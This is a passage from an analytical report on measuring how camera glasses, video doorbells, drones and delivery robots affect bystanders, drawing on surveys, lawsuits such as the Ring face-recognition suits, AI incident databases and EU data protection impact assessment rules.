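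The question may have encouraged agreement, because a note attached to the statement gave examples such as photographs taken without consent. Most respondents also agreed with other statements, with 65% saying the glasses endanger their wearers, for instance by distracting them, and 78% saying the glasses help some disabled people. Earlier in the survey, people who had heard of the glasses could write down whatever came to mind, and only 2% mentioned privacy. That figure probably understates concern about privacy, because people can care about a problem without thinking of it first.

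Another question, closer to a bystander's position, was how people would feel near a wearer in public. They could choose up to three reactions. The most common was wariness (41%), followed by curiosity (30%) and unease (24%), and 14% said they would be indifferent. At least one negative reaction was chosen by 58%, and at least one positive reaction by 38%. 86% said it would bother them to be photographed or filmed without being told.

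Just over a third of French adults (36%) wanted a pair of the glasses, and 91% of those expected to take photos or videos with them, which makes about 33% of all adults. Since 86% would mind others filming them unannounced, at least 19% of adults must both expect to film with the glasses and object to other wearers filming them without telling them. These people may plan to ask first, or to film only landscapes. The survey did not ask what anyone would do on meeting a wearer.

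*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 293 people in China as bystanders and 232 current or potential users of camera glasses as wearers. Both groups considered the same six scenes: a street with travel companions, a shopping mall, a work meeting, a hospital, a private party and a gym.

Bystanders' privacy concern averaged 5.07 on a seven-point scale, against 4.59 for wearers. The gap was widest at the party among friends (0.79 points) and was not significant in the hospital or the meeting. The researchers also asked about five kinds of information a wearer could give and five protective measures a wearer could take. Overall, the two groups differed significantly on only two of the ten, control over sharing the footage and asking for consent beforehand, which are among the measures that would restrict a wearer most.

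The gap may partly reflect who took part. The researchers recruited bystanders through university mailing lists and wearers through enthusiast groups and brand forums, so the wearers probably liked the product to begin with. Randomly assigning people from a single pool to the two roles would separate the effect of the role from that of enthusiasm.

Between 52% and 80% of bystanders said they would avoid the camera, depending on the scene, with the highest share in the mall. Between 26% and 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop. In most scenes, 10% to 15% said they would simply accept the recording, but 35% said so for a work meeting, where objecting could cause trouble with colleagues or a boss. This is consistent with the deterrence account of chilling effects, in which people with more to lose are more careful.

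Bystanders who knew the glasses well were about as concerned as those who did not, whereas wearers with more experience worried less. This is only weak evidence against the idea that bystanders get used to a device, because the researchers compared different people at one point in time and only 4.4% of the bystanders had ever used the glasses.

All of these answers concern imagined encounters. For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno wore a mock-up of the glasses in cafés and then interviewed 31 people who had been sitting nearby. Most were either indifferent to the device or disliked it. The sample is small and the device is out of date, but indifference seems to be much more common in a real café than in the French survey, where 14% were indifferent.

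### Doorbells

Couriers encounter doorbell cameras, often many times a day. For *At the Digital Doorstep*, a report from the US research institute Data & Society, Nguyen and Zelickson (2022) interviewed delivery drivers and doorbell owners across the United States. They focused on Ring cameras and Amazon Flex drivers, who are gig workers with few protections.

They found that customers use their cameras to monitor drivers, instruct them and get them punished. This matters for the theory of chilling effects because a customer can complain about a courier whose income depends on staying in favour, whereas a householder has little power over a passer-by. Vice's *Ring Cameras Are Being Used to Control and Surveil Overworked Delivery Workers* reports that drivers go along with customers' demands. This is stronger evidence than a stated intention because it describes past behaviour.

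The cameras can also help drivers. Nguyen told Marketplace, a US radio programme, that drivers liked seeing a camera as backup, presumably because the footage could support them in a dispute. A survey question about whether drivers like cameras would therefore miss much of what the interviews found.

Interviews are useful for learning how this kind of monitoring works, but poor for measuring how common it is. Nguyen and Zelickson conclude that owners use these cameras mainly to manage workers. To establish that, they would have needed to record what a representative group of owners does with its cameras, because an owner who never watches the courier has little to say about it in an interview.

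Forum posts have the same weakness, since people with nothing to complain about rarely post. *Who's Watching Your Porch*, a New York Times article by Herrman, quotes a UPS worker who feared being taken for a thief when he walked up to a house where parcels were already waiting. A mail carrier asked colleagues whether anyone else felt "kind of creeped out" by the recording. These posts are useful for writing survey questions, such as whether couriers have avoided a porch with parcels on it in the past month.

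Neighbours are harder to study. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) reviews earlier research and distinguishes visitors, people who live with the device's owner, and "uninvolved" bystanders such as neighbours and passers-by. It reports that people's concerns depend strongly on their relationship with the owner, so a guest's answers are a poor substitute for a neighbour's. Guests have usually chosen to visit and can leave, but a device may have a neighbour's front door in view for years.

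*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) covers neighbours by examining real cases and the privacy policies of 20 doorbells and cameras, but it does not survey them. A good survey would compare people living opposite a doorbell camera with people in similar homes that face none. It would ask both groups how often they had sat outside or chatted on the doorstep in the past month, and mention cameras only at the end, so that the earlier questions didn't remind people that they might be on film.

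### Drones

The most useful drone survey covers people who lived in an area with drone delivery. Wing, a sister company of Google, began delivering by drone in Christiansburg, Virginia, in 2019. Lee Vinsel and colleagues at Virginia Tech later surveyed the town's residents, and 87% of the 821 who replied felt positive about drone delivery. But most residents did not reply, and the university was Wing's partner in the trial. Respondents could also order deliveries themselves, so the result mixes the views of customers and bystanders. Someone who disliked the noise but liked the service could have answered positively.

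In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Americans said that drones should not be allowed near people's homes. If they saw one near their own home, 58% said they would be curious and 26% said they would be nervous. As with the glasses, people seem to be curious about drones even though many object to them.

People's views of drones depend on what the drones are used for. The EU's aviation safety agency surveyed about 3,700 people in six European urban areas for a 2021 study of drones and air taxis, and they favoured medical and emergency flights over other uses. The operator seems to matter as well. In a 2015 Reuters/Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of Americans supported police using drones to solve crimes, while about four in ten opposed private ownership altogether. But these two questions differ in purpose as well as operator. A better test would describe the same flight over the same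 garden and change only the operator.

*Flying Eyes and Hidden Controllers* (2016), an American interview study, found that people had privacy concerns about drones flown by governments, organisations and individuals. Interviewees judged flights partly by whether the drone was over public or private space, but they disagreed about which spaces were private. Respondents may therefore interpret a survey question about drones "in public places" differently. All of this research is at least five years old, and apart from the Christiansburg survey, it mostly concerned hypothetical flights.

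### Delivery robots

In autumn 2021, during a pilot of Kiwibot's delivery robots in San José, California, graduate students surveyed 82 people on the street and in a shopping mall. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports that more than 90% reacted positively to the robots and more than 80% felt safe or very safe around them. More than 70% also said they would consider having a robot deliver to them, so enthusiasm for the service may have influenced the other answers.

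Longer interviews with 26 residents and 13 people from community organisations revealed more worries. Their main safety concern was that robots would block sidewalks or crosswalks for disabled people. Many also feared that the robots' cameras were recording them, although the city had banned recording during the pilot. Alexander thinks they probably didn't know about the ban. A survey of privacy worries would have found real fear here, even though no data was actually lost.

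Researchers in Arizona have surveyed students who already share their campus with robots. *Reported pedestrian and bicyclist comfort with sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions* (2025) used a stated choice experiment, in which respondents compare or rate described situations that differ in a few features, and researchers work out how much each feature matters. If people are less comfortable on a narrow path than on a wide one when everything else is the same, the difference is the effect of width. Planners can learn from this which conditions people dislike, but someone who rates a path as uncomfortable may still walk along it.

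British polling has been less favourable. In October 2026 the pedestrian charity Living Streets called for a ban on delivery robots and cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said robots should not be on pavements. About four in five thought the robots might create difficulties for blind or less mobile pedestrians. According to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026), the charity did not give the sample size or polling dates. Its own campaign page, *My pavements are not for sale*, gives the first figure as half of Britons rather than 60%. The charity may have used two polls or treated "don't know" answers differently, but outsiders can't tell which without the full results.

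An earlier YouGov poll, from February and March 2025, found less opposition, with 37% of British online shoppers saying they felt negative about robots delivering packages. Opinion may have hardened since then, but the polls also asked people about different roles. Someone who is happy to receive a parcel from a robot can still dislike meeting one on a narrow pavement.

The four-in-five figure is a prediction about disabled people, made mostly by people who were presumably not disabled. The Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB) surveyed 1,200 blind and partially sighted people, though about obstacles in general and not about robots. Huseyin (2025) reports in *RNIB calls for action on pavement obstructions* that 92% said they had to walk in the road to avoid things blocking the pavement. Asked about barriers they had met in the previous three months, 82% named parked vehicles.

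The RNIB's questions would be a good model for a survey about robots because they concern actual events recent enough to remember. RNIB's *In My Way* (2025) also reports that blind and partially sighted people cannot make all the journeys they want or need to. Street interviews miss this problem among people who have stopped going out. Living Streets says people have told it that robots will discourage them from leaving home, but this is a stated intention, collected by a campaign. The UK government says its planned trials will examine the effect on pedestrians, particularly the most vulnerable. If it surveyed disabled residents before the robots arrived and again a year later, it could compare the journeys they had made with those they had given up.

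### Measuring chilling effects with a scale

Researchers have mostly written their own questions about chilling effects, so differences between studies may come from the wording. *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* offers a tested set of questions. Its developers collected possible questions from earlier research and interviews, had experts check them, and asked people to think aloud while answering, which reveals questions that people misread. They then tested the questions on 415 members of an online panel. The full scale has 16 questions about company surveillance and 26 about government surveillance, and the short versions have eight and nine.

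Using several questions reduces chance variation, because a person's answer to any one question depends partly on mood and wording. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If answers to any two questions on the scale have a correlation of r, the reliability of a score based on k questions is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.3, a single question has a reliability of 0.30, eight questions reach 0.77, and 16 reach 0.87. A study needs fewer people to detect a given difference as reliability rises, so a study with the eight questions would need about 40% as many people as a study with one. The formula also explains how the short versions can do nearly as well as the full ones, which is valuable when the expected effects are as small as those in the Swiss experiment.

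A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing, such as a general dislike of technology. Validation is meant to rule this out by checking that scores relate to other measures as expected. The scale's developers found that the questions formed three groups for companies and three for governments, and that these groups only partly matched. People therefore seem to hold back in different ways depending on whether a company or a government is watching, and a question about "surveillance" in general would miss this difference.

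Neither version quite fits a neighbour's doorbell, where a private person owns the camera and a company stores the footage. The developers also wrote the scale for people using media, so it would not detect that a courier had stopped resting on a step. Researchers could borrow the method but would have to write and validate new questions. They should also check some answers against observed behaviour, because a panel survey can only compare answers with each other.

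### Do people overstate or understate the change?

The food delivery company Deliveroo is starting to use delivery robots in Britain. Its chief executive, Miki Kuusi, told Business Matters that it is easy to list fears in theory but that robots blend in once they are on the streets. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but research on intentions gives his claim some support. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. Behaviour changed by only about half as much as intentions, 0.36 standard deviations against 0.66.

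Bystanders' stated intentions may be even less reliable. Wang and colleagues let people choose as many reactions as they liked from a list, and choosing one took no effort. Avoiding a camera in a real mall means leaving a shop or turning away from a friend. The 80% who said they would avoid the camera there are best understood as people who would prefer not to be filmed, of whom a smaller share would act on that preference.

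But surveys can also miss changes that do happen. In San José, the students who did the survey also watched the robots for 12 hours and repeatedly saw people stop, walk round them or change direction. Yet none of the people interviewed mentioned seeing or hearing of a robot blocking the sidewalk. They were not necessarily the people the students had watched, but stepping round a robot may also be too minor to remember. Gradual changes are even harder to notice. A woman who has slowly come to prefer the other side of the street may put it down to the shade, unaware that a product influenced her. Penney, who describes chilling effects as a form of conformity, argues that people often do not realise they are conforming.

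Surveys and interviews can miss effects on people who don't know about a device. According to *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps*, bystanders may not know that smart home devices are present or what data they collect. Blind people, like the participants in *If sighted people know, I should be able to know*, may miss even a camera in plain view. A survey can correctly find no chilling effect in someone who doesn't know about a camera, even though the camera may have stored her faceprint.

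Survey errors in opposite directions can partly cancel and produce a plausible figure. Suppose that 10% of the people on a street have changed their route because of cameras, but only three in ten of them have noticed. If 5% of everyone else wrongly blame the cameras for a change they made for another reason, then 3% + 4.5% = 7.5% of people will report changing their route because of the cameras. That looks close to the true 10%, but most of those reports are mistaken, and most of the people the cameras did affect are missed. Follow-up interviews with those who reported a change would then mostly reach people who had not changed their route because of the cameras.

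To reduce both kinds of error, researchers could give volunteers a phone app that records their walking routes for some months before and after a street gets cameras or robots. They would ask about reasons only afterwards, and only where a route had changed. People who dislike surveillance most would probably refuse to be tracked, so the study would underestimate the effect on them.

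## Court cases, complaints and incident records

Courts can test an account in ways that an interviewer cannot, because witnesses testify under oath, the other side questions them, and a judge can order a company to hand over its records. A single trial can therefore prove that a kind of harm occurs and show how it came about. It cannot show how often the harm occurs, because most people a product affects never go to court, and those who do are rarely typical.

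Many lawsuits also end before anyone tests the evidence. The complaint that opens a US lawsuit contains only the plaintiff's allegations. A judge who lets the suit proceed has decided only that the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true.

### A neighbour's microphones and a drone over a garden

The English case Fairhurst v Woodard produced findings of fact. Mary Fairhurst sued her neighbour Jon Woodard over a Ring doorbell and several other cameras around his home in Thame, Oxfordshire, which he said he used to deter thieves. In October 2021, Judge Melissa Clarke assessed each device separately at the Oxford County Court.

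Judge Clarke accepted the doorbell's video, which caught Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past. She did not accept the sound recording, because the microphones picked up conversations from well beyond the cameras' range, including those of people who might not know the device was there. She held that Woodard could have protected his home by less intrusive means. He was a controller under data protection law because his devices recorded beyond his own boundary, and he had broken that law. Clarke also found that he had harassed Fairhurst, partly by misleading her about what the cameras did. Fairhurst's claim in nuisance failed.

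The finding about sound matters most for other bystanders because anyone who walked past a similar doorbell with the sound on could have been overheard in the same way. The harassment finding depended on Woodard's behaviour, and most doorbell owners presumably don't mislead their neighbours. Fairhurst had moved out of her home by the time of the judgment, a much larger change in behaviour than any in the surveys, but the dispute with Woodard may have contributed as much as the cameras did. County court decisions don't bind other courts.

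The best-documented American drone case began in Hillview, Kentucky, in July 2015, when William Merideth shot down a camera drone belonging to David Boggs. Merideth said it had hovered low over his garden while his daughters were outside. Boggs produced flight data indicating that the drone was more than 200 feet up. A county judge heard witnesses who had seen the drone below the treetops, concluded that it had invaded the family's privacy, and dismissed the criminal charges against Merideth.

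Boggs then sued in federal court for $1,500 and asked for a ruling on whether the drone had been trespassing. In March 2017 the judge dismissed the suit because it belonged in a state court, so he never decided how high a landowner's rights extend. Even with witnesses and a flight log, it remained unclear what the camera had been pointed at, because the log recorded the drone's position but not the camera's view.

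Merideth's reaction was closer to reactance, the urge to push back, and was the opposite of a chilling effect. The case arose because he fired a shotgun, and a neighbour who quietly went indoors would have left no court file, so it isn't evidence that people under drones usually push back.

### The doorbell suits of 2026

On 1 June 2026, Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring in the federal court in western Washington, where Amazon has its headquarters (*Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc*, 2026). He alleges that Ring made a faceprint of him without his knowledge when he visited the homes of friends and relatives whose Ring cameras had Familiar Faces switched on. He believes that Ring still has the faceprint.

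Sigwalt says he lost the value of his data, received no payment for it, and suffered an intrusion in places where he expected privacy. He also describes stress from not knowing when or where a camera might collect his face. His lawyers say he would have stayed away from the cameras if he had known. This claim is like a survey answer about avoiding cameras, and it is hard to believe that he would have stopped visiting his family.

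Sigwalt wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face Familiar Faces has processed, a group that his lawyers put at thousands or even millions of people. Biometric Update lists six legal claims: breaches of Virginia's laws on consumer protection, appropriation and computer crime, plus intrusion upon seclusion, negligence and unjust enrichment. Legislators did not write these statutes with doorbell cameras in mind. The appropriation law, for example, forbids using someone's name or picture for purposes of trade without written consent. Sigwalt argues that Amazon advertises Familiar Faces as a reason to buy a camera, so his face has helped to sell cameras.

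The companies mainly respond to the consent problem by leaving it to the camera's owner. Ring told EFF that it expects customers to follow the law and shows them an in-app message saying they may need people's consent. Sigwalt's lawyers reply that visitors may never learn that face recognition was running. They also argue that Ring must know how to comply with stricter laws, since it withholds the feature where those laws apply.

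According to *Amazon.com Ring Camera Data Privacy Class Action*, a page by Hagens Berman, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, the suit is now called Ortega v. Amazon.com and is before Judge Kymberly Evanson, and the plaintiffs have filed an amended complaint.

Google faces similar claims over its Nest cameras. Virginia residents brought the first suit in late June 2026, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*, and two more followed in July. Levine (2026), in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, reports that Judge Edward Davila combined all three in the federal court for northern California on 4 September, as In re Nest Privacy Litigation. He gave the plaintiffs until 19 October to file a single amended complaint.

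The plaintiff in one of the July suits, a Californian named Miller, alleges that Nest cameras captured her face as she walked through neighbourhoods and visited homes. She argues that because people tend to take the same routes, the same cameras scan them repeatedly and link their visits. She also alleges that Google has no way to exclude children and does not disclose how long it keeps unfamiliar faces. She says she had no way to find out which devices had scanned her.

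This kind of ignorance is central to Amazon and Ring's defence. In September they asked the court to dismiss the Ring case (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their faces, and that the plaintiffs cannot use broad state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorised. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026, and neither case has produced a finding that any particular bystander's face was scanned.

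### Proving that it was your face

Sigwalt is better placed to answer the first argument than most bystanders. He knows whose homes he visited, so he could ask his friends whether they had turned the feature on and check whether he appears in their libraries. He did not name a home, date or camera in his original complaint. A courier who visits 150 doors a day could hardly ask at each one, and a passer-by would not know whom to ask.

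Ring's own records may do little to show whose faces were scanned. If the company cannot list every camera that has detected a given person, as it told EFF, it cannot simply look Sigwalt up. It also says that it removes unnamed faces after 30 days without recognition, so evidence of a scan can disappear before the person suspects one. Sigwalt's lawyers say that the defendants' records will identify the members of the class, but a faceprint without a name does not identify anyone by itself. Somebody would have to photograph each claimant and search for a match, which would repeat the face scanning that the claimants object to. With Nest, claimants might also need to know the camera model, because newer models keep profiles on the device and Google may not hold them.

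It can be nearly certain that a product has harmed many people even when the harm to each of them is unproven. Suppose that one video doorbell in 50 has face recognition switched on, and that a million people have each called at ten homes with video doorbells. Each person has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of having had their face scanned at least once, so around 180,000 of them have been scanned. But a plaintiff in a civil trial usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, and the odds are more than four to one against any given person in the million having been scanned.

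Couriers are much more likely to be scanned than occasional visitors. A courier who stops at 50 homes with doorbells in a day has a 64% chance of being scanned at least once that day, and a scan would be close to certain after a few different rounds. That higher probability would make couriers much better plaintiffs, although judges are often reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone. Couriers also have more to lose by suing a company they deliver for.

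### Why courts want an injury

Even a bystander who can prove that the scan happened must show that it injured her. US federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means that she has suffered a concrete injury of her own, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy it. The first condition is hard to meet when the harm is diffuse.

In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The US Supreme Court held that these 1,853 had standing to sue and that the other 6,332 did not, because nobody outside the company had seen their files. A faceprint that is stored in a householder's library and never triggers an alert looks a lot like one of those 6,332 files. A courier whose name appears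 on the householder's phone has a better case for standing, because the householder has received the information.

The appeals court that covers Washington and California has reached different results on standing in privacy cases. In Patel v. Facebook (2019), it held that making a face template without consent invades a person's concrete interests, even if nothing further happens. This is probably the doorbell plaintiffs' best precedent, but the claim rested on an Illinois law specific to biometric data, and the decision came before TransUnion. In Popa v. Microsoft (2025), the same court held that a woman had no standing to sue over Microsoft software that recorded her clicks and movements on a pet supplies website, because the recording revealed nothing embarrassing or private.

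*Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (Lia, 2026) reports that courts still ask for facts showing that "highly offensive" information was disclosed. A face on a porch is visible to anyone on the street, so Amazon can argue that seeing it offends no one. The plaintiffs can reply that a passer-by forgets a face and cannot turn it into a permanent numerical record. Lia also notes that companies can still win early by arguing that people consented through a privacy policy. That defence should be much weaker against bystanders, who were never asked to accept one.

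The outcome of a case can depend as much on the law it is brought under as on the facts. Illinois's biometric privacy statute lets people sue when a company collects their biometric data without consent, and in Rosenbach v. Six Flags (2019) the state's Supreme Court held that they need not show further harm. A federal judge allowed an earlier suit against Ring to proceed under that statute, even though the plaintiffs did not own its doorbells, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sigwalt has to rely on general laws, so the second argument in Amazon's motion could hurt his case even if he can prove that Ring scanned him.

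People with no connection to a company can establish standing when the evidence is publicly visible. Bloomberg Law's *Ancestry.com Trims Suit Over Teachers, Students Likeness in Ads* (2026) describes a former teacher's suit against the genealogy company for using teachers' and students' names and likenesses to promote its subscriptions. In March a federal judge in California found that she had standing but cut back other parts of the suit. People can see from an ad that a company used their picture, and how, but they can't see a faceprint on its server or what the company does with it.

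Claims based on chilling effects do worst of all in court. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), people who objected to the US Army's surveillance of civilian political activity said its existence discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough without a specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups said they had been flying abroad to talk to people in person because they feared the government was intercepting their calls. The court held, five to four, that they could not show that interception of their own calls was imminent, and that money spent avoiding a speculative threat did not count as an injury.

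Under Clapper's reasoning, a canvasser who avoids a street because it may have face recognition has no case, even if strong evidence shows that canvassers generally avoid such streets. The rule keeps people from suing over any policy just because they fear it. But it also makes the absence of successful lawsuits over chilling effects weak evidence about whether those effects are common.

Class actions are supposed to help with harms that are too small for anyone to sue over alone. Sigwalt's lawyers cite estimates that value one person's facial data at $20 to $134. That is too little to justify hiring a lawyer, but a million people with that claim could together recover between $20 million and $134 million. The estimates come from digital identity companies and concern savings for businesses, such as from preventing fraud, so they are a poor guide to what a bystander loses. A class action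 also doesn't help a person who can't show that she belongs to the class. Lia warns that judges may reject a proposed class early if its definition doesn't match the alleged harm, which could be a problem for a class of everyone who had walked past a Ring camera.

### Robots on a Chicago sidewalk

Some effects on bystanders reach the public record without a lawsuit. In the first week of September 2026, a runner named Becca Ostien filmed several delivery robots blocking a sidewalk in Chicago. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports that Coco, which operates the robots, attributed the blockage to a "sidewalk deployment error" that caused several of them to reroute at the same moment as they left their station for the day. Coco apologised and said it had cleared the robots within minutes, corrected the routing and added safeguards.

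This short episode adds to the street studies, which mostly looked at one robot meeting one or two people. Robots running the same software can make the same mistake at once, so a fleet can block a path that any single robot would leave passable. The only available account of the cause comes from the company, which has an interest in describing the fault as brief and solved but had little reason to invent a routing error.

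The video is almost no evidence of how often such jams happen. Ostien happened to be running past, and a similar jam with no one there to film it would probably have gone unreported. ABC7 Chicago also reports that two delivery robots, one from Coco and one from Serve Robotics, had crashed into bus shelters in the city earlier in the year. Two crashes would be a bad record for ten robots but perhaps a good one for a thousand. To work out a rate, researchers would need the distance the robots had travelled, which the companies know but news reports seldom include.

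### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect reports like these so that researchers can look for patterns. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository accept submissions, which people then review. The OECD's monitor gathers incidents automatically.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers all 499 incidents from the first two collections in which a generative AI system, one that produces text, images, audio or video, was at fault. Two of the researchers read each incident and recorded who was harmed, how, and what had gone wrong, settling disagreements by discussion. They separated people who had dealt with the system directly and intentionally from those who had not, which is close to the distinction between users and bystanders.

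Most of the incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system. In 301 of the 499, the problem lay in how somebody used the AI, and 198 involved malicious use, much of it deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people). Some scammers defrauded companies by impersonating their executives, and other users made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. The users got what they wanted and took little risk. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to protect outsiders, who often have to rely on slow remedies such as suing.

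An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues reached the opposite result. As Li and colleagues describe it, the study used language models to classify 639 reports about AI of all kinds and found that the vast majority described harm to the person interacting with the system. Both teams found that harms to autonomy were the most common, but most harms in the Velázquez study were not malicious.

Li and colleagues think generative AI harms different people than scoring or recommendation systems do, because anyone can use it to make something that hurts a third party, while those systems mostly affect the person they score or advise. A separate study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues also found that most of the harm fell on people other than the user.

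The methods may also explain part of the gap. One team read its reports and the other relied on software, and a small difference in definition could change whether many incidents are counted as harming users or outsiders. A courier at a face-recognising doorbell did not intend to interact with it, so Li and colleagues would count her as an outsider. A researcher who asked only whether the system had dealt with her directly could count her as a user. Where reports lacked detail, Li and colleagues also assumed the worst plausible outcome, which affects how serious the incidents look. Neither study shows what share of the harm from doorbells, drones or delivery robots falls on bystanders, because deepfakes dominate one and the other combines all kinds of AI.

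Both studies also depend on what people report. Li and colleagues warn that sensational and easily understood harms, such as deepfake impersonations, may be overrepresented, while problems in design and development may be missing because companies have no duty to publish them. They also note that both collections define an incident as a single event, and in AIAAIC's case a sudden one. Harms that build up over months or years without such an event are therefore unlikely to appear. Some of these harms, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, may fall mainly on users, so including them could shift the balance between users and outsiders in either direction.

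The effects of consumer products on bystanders are often cumulative in this way. A privacy loss of $2.5 million a year spread across 100,000 couriers would not produce a single incident. Such harm tends to enter the databases only after someone takes an action that a journalist can date. OECD's *Amazon Sued Over Ring Doorbell's AI Facial Recognition and Privacy Violations* (2026) is an entry from 2 June, the day after Sigwalt filed his suit and about six months after Ring launched the feature. Its AI-generated summary mentions millions of affected people, but in a count of entries it would have the same weight as one robot hitting a bus shelter.

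Li and colleagues found one case in which a slow harm led to a distinct event. People had been sending magazines large numbers of poor stories written by AI. Each story took an editor only a few minutes, and none would have been reported as an incident on its own. The problem became an incident when several magazines closed their online submission pages, which also shut out writers who had never used AI.

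## What impact-assessment rules ask about bystanders

Courts and incident databases record harm after it has happened. In principle, an impact assessment could cover the courier's faceprint, the canvasser's detour and the pedestrian's step into the road before a product is released. The text of the rule determines whether it has to, and five points matter in particular: who must assess, what triggers the duty, whether people who don't use the product count, whether a change in their behaviour counts, and whether anyone must add up small effects across many devices.

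Seven rules or sets of rules come closest to covering consumer products. Three are EU laws, two are voluntary frameworks that any company can adopt, and two apply only to governments.

### Data protection impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Three cases always need one: serious decisions about people based on extensive automated profiling, large-scale use of sensitive data (including biometric data that identifies someone), and large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

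For other processing, the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2017 with nine criteria, such as sensitive data, systematic monitoring, vulnerable people and new technology. Processing that meets two of them will usually need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A doorbell with face recognition uses sensitive data and monitors everyone who approaches, so it meets two even if only one is in use. These criteria will probably remain in use. In March, the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, discussed a common DPIA template that draws on the 2017 guidelines, according to its minutes (EDPB, 2026).

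The assessment must cover risks to "data subjects", meaning anyone whose personal data the controller processes. This includes bystanders, so the courier has the same standing as the doorbell's owner. When choosing safeguards, the controller must also consider the interests of "other persons concerned". Data from Ruth's sister reveals Ruth's politics, but Ruth becomes a data subject only once the platform attaches that inference to her. Before that, she is at best one of the "other persons concerned". The controller must also seek data subjects' views "where appropriate", but the controller decides whether consulting them is appropriate.

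Article 35 does not mention changes in behaviour. The 2017 guidelines partly fill this gap by interpreting "rights and freedoms" to include freedom of speech and movement as well as privacy. A canvasser who avoids a street because of its cameras is using her freedom of movement a little less. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted in October, warns more explicitly that people who feel watched may "alter their behaviour, suppress spontaneity, and conform to social norms", which is close to Penney's account of chilling effects as conformity. The EDPB calls the statement preliminary, and it covers only glasses. But a company that left chilling effects out of a DPIA for a similar product would now have trouble arguing that they are unrelated to data protection.

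A data protection impact assessment only has to cover effects that come from processing personal data, so an assessment of a delivery robot can leave out the delay to a wheelchair user stuck behind it and still comply.

A DPIA's results depend most on who writes it when many small uses add up. Suppose 100,000 households switch on face recognition, and each camera scans five visitors a day. A householder who assesses her own doorbell will find five scans a day, mostly of people she knows, and may reasonably conclude that the risk is small. If the manufacturer is also a controller, it has to assess 500,000 scans a day, and the number of people affected is one of the factors in the guidelines. Article 35 allows one assessment to cover a set of similar operations, so a railway company can assess the cameras in all its stations together, but it does not require separate householders to combine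 their assessments.

### The camera under the eaves

Many householders are exempt from Article 35 because the GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household" activities. The leading case on this household exemption concerns a Czech homeowner, František Ryneš. In October 2007, after somebody had repeatedly broken his windows, he began using a camera fixed under the eaves of his house. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite, and it recorded over old footage. Within days a catapult shot broke another window. Ryneš gave the recording to the police, who identified two suspects. One of them challenged the filming as unlawful, and the Czech data protection office agreed.

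In 2014 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the exemption did not cover Ryneš. His camera filmed part of a public space, and the court held that such filming cannot be purely personal. The exemption did not apply even though he only wanted to protect his family. The court said this purpose could still help to justify the filming under the law, so he might be allowed to have the camera.

The case arose under the GDPR's predecessor, which worded the exemption in nearly the same way. In the English case about Woodard's cameras, Judge Clarke found that a doorbell that covers the street makes its owner a controller. A doorbell whose view ends at the owner's hedge is harder to classify. EDPB guidelines on video devices exempt a camera in a fenced garden that only the owner and his family regularly enter. That example doesn't settle whether the exemption applies when a courier, who is not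 family, walks up the path every week. A drone camera over a neighbour's garden also seems to be directed away from the pilot's private setting, although the court ruled on a fixed camera.

The exemption covers only the person using the device. The EDPB points out that the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. A company becomes a controller if it helps to decide the purposes and means, for example when its AI analyses an image of other people to answer a question from someone wearing camera glasses. It then has its own duties and should not rely on the wearer to inform bystanders. The same reasoning would probably make a doorbell manufacturer a controller for face recognition that it designed and runs on its own servers. The manufacturer could argue that it only follows the owner's instructions, which would make it a processor. Processors have to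 help with a DPIA but don't have to write one.

### Hamburg's analysis of Meta's glasses

Ryneš's camera was fixed in place, but the Hamburg data protection commissioner has since considered a wearable one, in a 53-page report on the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses published on 10 September 2026. The report concludes that filming people outside the wearer's close family and friends will be unlawful except in rare cases, because the wearer cannot in practice get their informed consent (quoted in Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*). PPC Land (2026) describes the legal reasoning in detail.

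The argument starts with the household exemption, which covers a grandparent filming a birthday party. A commuter who can ask an AI assistant about the strangers on a train is more like someone operating a body-worn camera, and the regulator relies on Ryneš and two other rulings to hold that the exemption does not reliably cover her. It also stops applying if she posts images publicly or if other people suffer a foreseeable disadvantage, such as being covertly recorded.

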